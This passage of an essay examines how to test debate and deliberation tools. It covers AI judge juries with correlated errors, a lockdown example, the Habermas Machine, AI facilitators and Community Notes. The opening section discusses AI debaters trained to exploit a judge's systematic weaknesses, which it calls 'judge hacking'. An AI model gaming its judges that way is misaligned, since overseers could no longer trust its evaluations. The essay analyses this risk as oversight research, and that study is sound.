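Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that intensive training will lead models to find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, proposes juries because debaters can steer a dispute towards points on which a single judge makes systematic errors.

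An invented example shows how much a jury's accuracy depends on its members making different errors. If each of 1,000 misleading arguments has a 10% chance of fooling any one judge, a single judge will fall for about 100 of them. If jurors make their errors independently, about 28 of the arguments will fool a majority of a three-member jury, and about one will fool a majority of a nine-member jury. If all the jurors are fooled by the same arguments, a jury of any size will still fall for about 100.

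AI judges seem to be closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports errors so similar across a panel of nine models that they were worth about two independent votes, and the best single model outperformed the panel. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. A standard formula shows why adding members doesn't solve this. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their scores is worth as much as averaging

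n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and a thousand are worth only 2.3.

Carro and colleagues found that mixing different models can help more than adding judges. But they report that Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, in a 2026 paper on judge hacking, consider the worst case crucial. In the invented example, three independent jurors remove most of the dangerous arguments, but 28 remain, and a debater in training needs to find only one. A varied jury would make judge hacking harder, but nobody has yet shown that it withstands debaters trained against it.

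### When the audience selects the arguments

The same problem can affect debate tools that don't use AI. Suppose a website ranks arguments about nuclear power by how many readers' minds they changed. A test at launch finds that readers become more accurate. Over the next year, contributors learn which arguments rise, and the page fills with whatever persuades readers, true or not. The launch result is then weak evidence about the current site, even though more readers than ever are changing their minds.

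Observers' accuracy is therefore a sound measure of a tool only while nobody selects the debaters for persuading those same observers. Such selection doesn't always do harm. Arnesen and colleagues' judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to beat each other, because each faced an opponent who could offer better evidence. But a tester has to measure accuracy again after the selection instead of assuming that the earlier score still holds.

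Testing debaters on new questions isn't enough if the tester only counts how often they persuade the usual observers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, success with the AI judge carried over to new problems better than success at getting correct answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. The tester needs questions with known answers and a second group of observers whose verdicts are never used to reward anyone. If only the regular observers become less accurate, the debaters have probably learned that group's particular weaknesses. If both groups become less accurate, they probably share the weakness, and adding similar observers won't remove it.

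## Questions with no known answer, and disputes that need a settlement

The accuracy test needs a known answer, but many of the disputes people care about most depend on values, or on facts that nobody can check yet. Alexander's example is whether a city was right to impose a lockdown. Nobody can look up the answer, so nobody can count how many readers of an argument map reached the right verdict. If the accuracy test works only for science-fiction stories and school mathematics, we may learn little from it about the disputes people build debate tools for.

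### Taking a lockdown apart

Suppose a city council is considering closing schools, shops and restaurants for six weeks during an epidemic. The two sides make claims of several kinds:

| Claim | Can an experimenter score it? |
|---|---|
| Hospital admissions doubled last month | Yes, from hospital records |
| If the city locks down, unemployment will pass 8% within six months | Only if the city locks down, and only after six months |
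| The lockdown would prevent 1,000 deaths | Only against an estimate, because the city can't both lock down and stay open |
| Preventing those deaths is worth $600 million | No, this depends on values |
| The government has no right to stop healthy people from seeing their families | No, this is a value judgment |

Suppose the lockdown would prevent 1,000 deaths, give each person saved another ten years of life on average, and cost $600 million in total. The city would be paying $60,000 for each year of life. Ann thinks a year of life is worth $100,000, so she supports the lockdown. Ben would pay only $30,000, because he thinks the money could do more good elsewhere, so he opposes it. Both have all the facts right, so an experimenter who marked one of them wrong would be judging their values.

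Cara shares Ann's values but believes the lockdown would prevent only 200 deaths. By that estimate, the lockdown would cost $300,000 per year of life saved, so she opposes it. If a debate tool corrected her estimate, she would change sides for a good reason.

The experimenter can therefore score Cara's estimate without scoring her verdict. The experimenter could also check whether people's verdicts fit their own values. After using a good tool, people who would pay more than $60,000 for a year of life should mostly support the lockdown, and people who would pay less should mostly oppose it. A tool could pass this check without bringing Ann and Ben any closer to agreement. But the check doesn't work for someone who thinks the lockdown is wrong at any price because it violates civil rights.

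Scoring only the factual parts has other weaknesses. The easiest facts to check may not be the ones that matter. Someone can know last month's hospital admissions exactly and still be wrong by a factor of five about how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, because that estimate comes from a model of the epidemic, which the two sides may dispute. People can also get every separate fact right and then combine them badly, which was one of Alexander's complaints about argument maps.

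### Substitutes for a known answer

Some questions will have answers later. Observers could forecast next month's hospital admissions, and the experimenter could calculate their Brier scores when the figures came out. But a forecast of what would happen without a lockdown never resolves if the city imposes one. A typical experiment would also need about 350 independent forecasts for each tool to distinguish one that makes people right 70% of the time from one that makes them right 60% of the time. Forecasts about a single epidemic aren't independent, since one new variant could make most of them wrong together. And the questions that resolve soon may have little to do with the main dispute, as the two camps in the study of AI risk found when they looked for cruxes.

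Expert verdicts are available sooner, and they work well for claims that researchers have already settled, such as the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used. On open questions, an experimenter who treats the experts' majority view as correct will give top marks to a tool that merely teaches people to defer to experts and mark down one that helps them notice an expert mistake. An epidemiologist also has no special authority on what a year of life is worth. Using the verdict of a panel that has just heard the debate, as in the Rootclaim contest, would be circular.

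The experimenter could also test the tool on similar questions that have known answers. Before giving the council a map of the lockdown debate, the experimenter could make maps about school closures in the 1918 influenza epidemic and ask readers what happened next in particular cities. Success would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to lockdowns, because the disease, the medicine and the economy were different. Questions with known answers may also be easier in general, because people have managed to settle them.

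Experimenters can also ask raters how good an observer's reasoning is, without asking whether the conclusion is true. This is a weak substitute, because the CREATE research found only a loose link between well-rated arguments and accurate answers. On a question like lockdowns, raters may also favor arguments for their own side.

Using several of these substitutes together is safer, because they fail for different reasons. If readers of a lockdown map made better forecasts and also did better on questions about 1918, deference to today's experts would be unlikely to explain both.

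### When people have to live with the result

In some disputes, whether an answer is good depends partly on whether both sides accept it. Suppose two divorced parents need a schedule for their children. Even if a psychologist could prove that one schedule was slightly better, it would be a poor choice if one parent refused to follow it and the other had to go back to court every month. A mediator's success should therefore depend partly on whether the parents agree, and it would be better still to check a year later whether they have kept to the agreement.

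Business partners and committees also have to work together after they decide. In the 1986 experiment on business strategy, groups that sought consensus made weaker recommendations but were more willing to work together again. For a committee that meets every week, that willingness could be worth a slightly worse decision.

In government, people have to obey decisions they voted against, so it matters whether they accept a decision even when they disagree with it. Ben may still think the lockdown is a mistake but comply because the council heard his objections and he can vote against its members next year. This would fail the agreement test, since his views are as far from Ann's as before. An experimenter interested in legitimacy should ask people whether they think the process was fair and whether they will follow the result.

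Philosophers of argument describe this as a tension between two ideals, correctness and participation. *Norms of Public Argumentation and the Ideals of Correctness and Participation* (Zenker, van Laar and colleagues, 2023) treats both as sources of political legitimacy. Correctness means that a policy meets some standard, such as truth, fairness or the general welfare. Participation means the people affected by a policy, or partly responsible for it, can take part in the argument about it.

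The two ideals support each other when useful information is spread among many people. Shopkeepers know what six weeks without customers would do to them, and nurses know how many beds are free, so a council that hears from both will probably decide better. But the ideals conflict when participants lack essential information, reject expert opinion or go along with the majority. Including more such people could make the decision worse, but excluding them would make it less legitimate.

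Philosophers also disagree about what makes a policy correct. On a substantive view, a policy can be wrong however people arrived at it. On a moderate procedural view, a good procedure is a sign that the policy is correct. On the most radical procedural view, agreement reached through a flawless process is part or all of what makes the policy correct, rather than just evidence that it is. Even then, an experimenter would have to show that the process was flawless, and couldn't do so by counting how many people came to agree.

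Zenker and colleagues don't say how to balance the two ideals. One natural compromise is to let experts estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent and let residents decide how to weigh those deaths against its costs. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the revision of the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which involved both the factual question of how long a patient is likely to live with a new kidney and the value question of whether that should count against older patients. In a process that took 20 years, experts, patients and advocates negotiated a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

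### The Habermas Machine

A faster way to find common ground would therefore be valuable. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator they built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. Each round took about 15 minutes:

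1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The machine repeated this to produce several statements.
3. The participants ranked those statements themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants ranked these too.

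In a separate comparison, one member of each of 75 groups acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether the participants' own views converged:

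group agreement = |percentage who agree − percentage who disagree|

A group split four to one has an agreement score of 80 − 20 = 60 points. After using the machine, groups' scores rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement scores didn't detectably change. This comparison suggests the mediation helped, but it doesn't show that the machine works better than an ordinary conversation, because these people couldn't talk to one another either.

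Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. According to an analysis of the text, the machine gave their views a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so it didn't simply side with the majority. Even so, participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, gave similar results. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that citizens' assemblies usually include.

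None of this shows whether anyone's judgment became more accurate. The questions had no known answers, and the machine doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions could lead to an ill-informed statement. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that a lockdown would prevent only 200 deaths, the machine could write a clear and popular statement based on that belief.

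The study also left out much of what matters in a settlement. It measured whether people endorsed a statement and what they thought soon afterwards, but the participants didn't have to live with any decision. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that nobody yet knows whether people who never meet will build enough trust to accept and carry out a policy in the long run.

In a small part of the study, 155 outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. A better test would have asked them how many group members held each view. That question has a known answer, so their answers would show whether the statements inform people about a disagreement or hide it.

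### Criticisms and later experiments

In the 2025 paper *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that people who write and rate statements on their own aren't deliberating, because they never have to defend their reasons to one another. He also argues that the designers misread Habermas, who thought people should enter a discussion open to agreement, not that they had to reach it.

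Wichers argues in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that the designers made agreement both the system's goal and its measure of success. This is partly right. They trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, so high endorsement shows only that the training worked. But they didn't train it to change people's positions on the issues, so the 8-point rise in agreement is a separate finding. Wichers's deeper objection, taken from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is that some values really conflict, and democracy has to manage those conflicts without ending them. Ann and Ben could both endorse a statement that "the council should protect lives and jobs", but the council still wouldn't know whether to close the schools.

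*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found that AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, although most participants preferred having one. Groups of three divided real money between charities after five minutes of online chat. In the main comparison, 675 people each held one discussion without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators. The facilitators joined a live chat, whereas the Habermas Machine mediated in private, so this isn't a failed replication. Agreement also had little room to increase, since the median group had a perfect agreement score after its discussion.

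The facilitators seemed to change where the money went. One charity's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with one facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the other. Parisi and colleagues suspect that by repeating people's proposals, the facilitators made unusual ones more influential. They hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation. Still, an experimenter who measured only agreement would have missed this possible change in the decision. Participants also said the facilitators made the discussion more inclusive, but speaking turns were no more evenly shared than before.

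AI facilitators can also be tested on questions with a best answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) asked groups to identify the best candidate, with 46 groups in each condition. In half of the groups where an AI facilitated the group as a whole, two or three members learned all of that candidate's exceptional strengths. Fewer groups achieved this with individual facilitation or none. The experiment measured whether a facilitator helps people share what they know, which a test of agreement alone would not measure.

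### Community Notes

The social network X uses agreement as a way to inform other people. Volunteers in its Community Notes programme write short corrections to posts that may be misleading, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The raters resemble debaters who have to reach agreement, but the notes are meant to benefit the millions of people who read them.

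An ordinary vote would let the larger side win. To avoid this, the algorithm tries to separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. Leaving out an adjustment for raters who are generous or harsh with every note, it predicts each rating as

rating = note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all three quantities from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. Suppose viewpoints are +1 on one side and −1 on the other. If 90% of the first side and 10% of the second rate note A favourably, its helpfulness is 0.5 and its slant is 0.4. If 70% of each side rate note B favourably, its helpfulness is 0.7 and its slant is zero. When 80 of 100 raters belong to the first side, note A gets 74 favourable ratings and note B gets 70. Note A would win a simple vote, but the algorithm ranks note B higher. X publishes notes whose helpfulness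 is above a threshold.

Agreement between political opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies, because opponents' biases are less likely to lead them to the same mistake. But both sides can share a false belief, and a correct note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

*The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) reviews the evidence on how well this works. Allen, Martel and Rand analyzed early notes and found that contributors mostly chose to correct their political opponents, but that the notes were accurate anyway. Another study found that people who saw notes agreed less with the misleading posts, which is close to testing whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. A third estimated that adding a note cut later reposts by 46%, though people can stop sharing a post without changing their minds about it.

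However, one analysis found that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election. Notes that do appear take 26 hours on average, and by then most people who will see the post have already seen it. Requiring both sides to take part may keep out some bad notes, but it also delays or blocks correct ones, so participation and correctness conflict here too.

Wack and colleagues then asked which false claims go uncorrected. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note between January 2024 and June 2025. Two people from a group of 382 rated how believable each post was and how hard it would be to check. Only 6.9% of the posts received a public note, with rates of 10.5% for posts that seemed easy to check and 4.6% for posts that seemed both believable and hard to check.

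Volunteers wrote about as many notes for the hard posts as for the easy ones, but fewer people rated the notes on hard posts. Raters didn't give those notes significantly more or fewer unfavourable ratings, so Wack and colleagues conclude that people were avoiding the effort of checking rather than disagreeing about the answer. The notes on hard posts also contained fewer links to sources, which may partly explain why fewer people rated them. An AI fact-checker found no clear sign that the hard claims were more likely to be true. The two people who rated each post's difficulty often disagreed, but random disagreement would normally hide a pattern rather than create one.

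Readers most need help with plausible claims. They might also assume that a post without a note has passed a check. Suppose half of the plausible posts about vaccines are false, 5% of the false ones get a note, and none of the true ones do. A post without a note would still have a 49% chance of being false.
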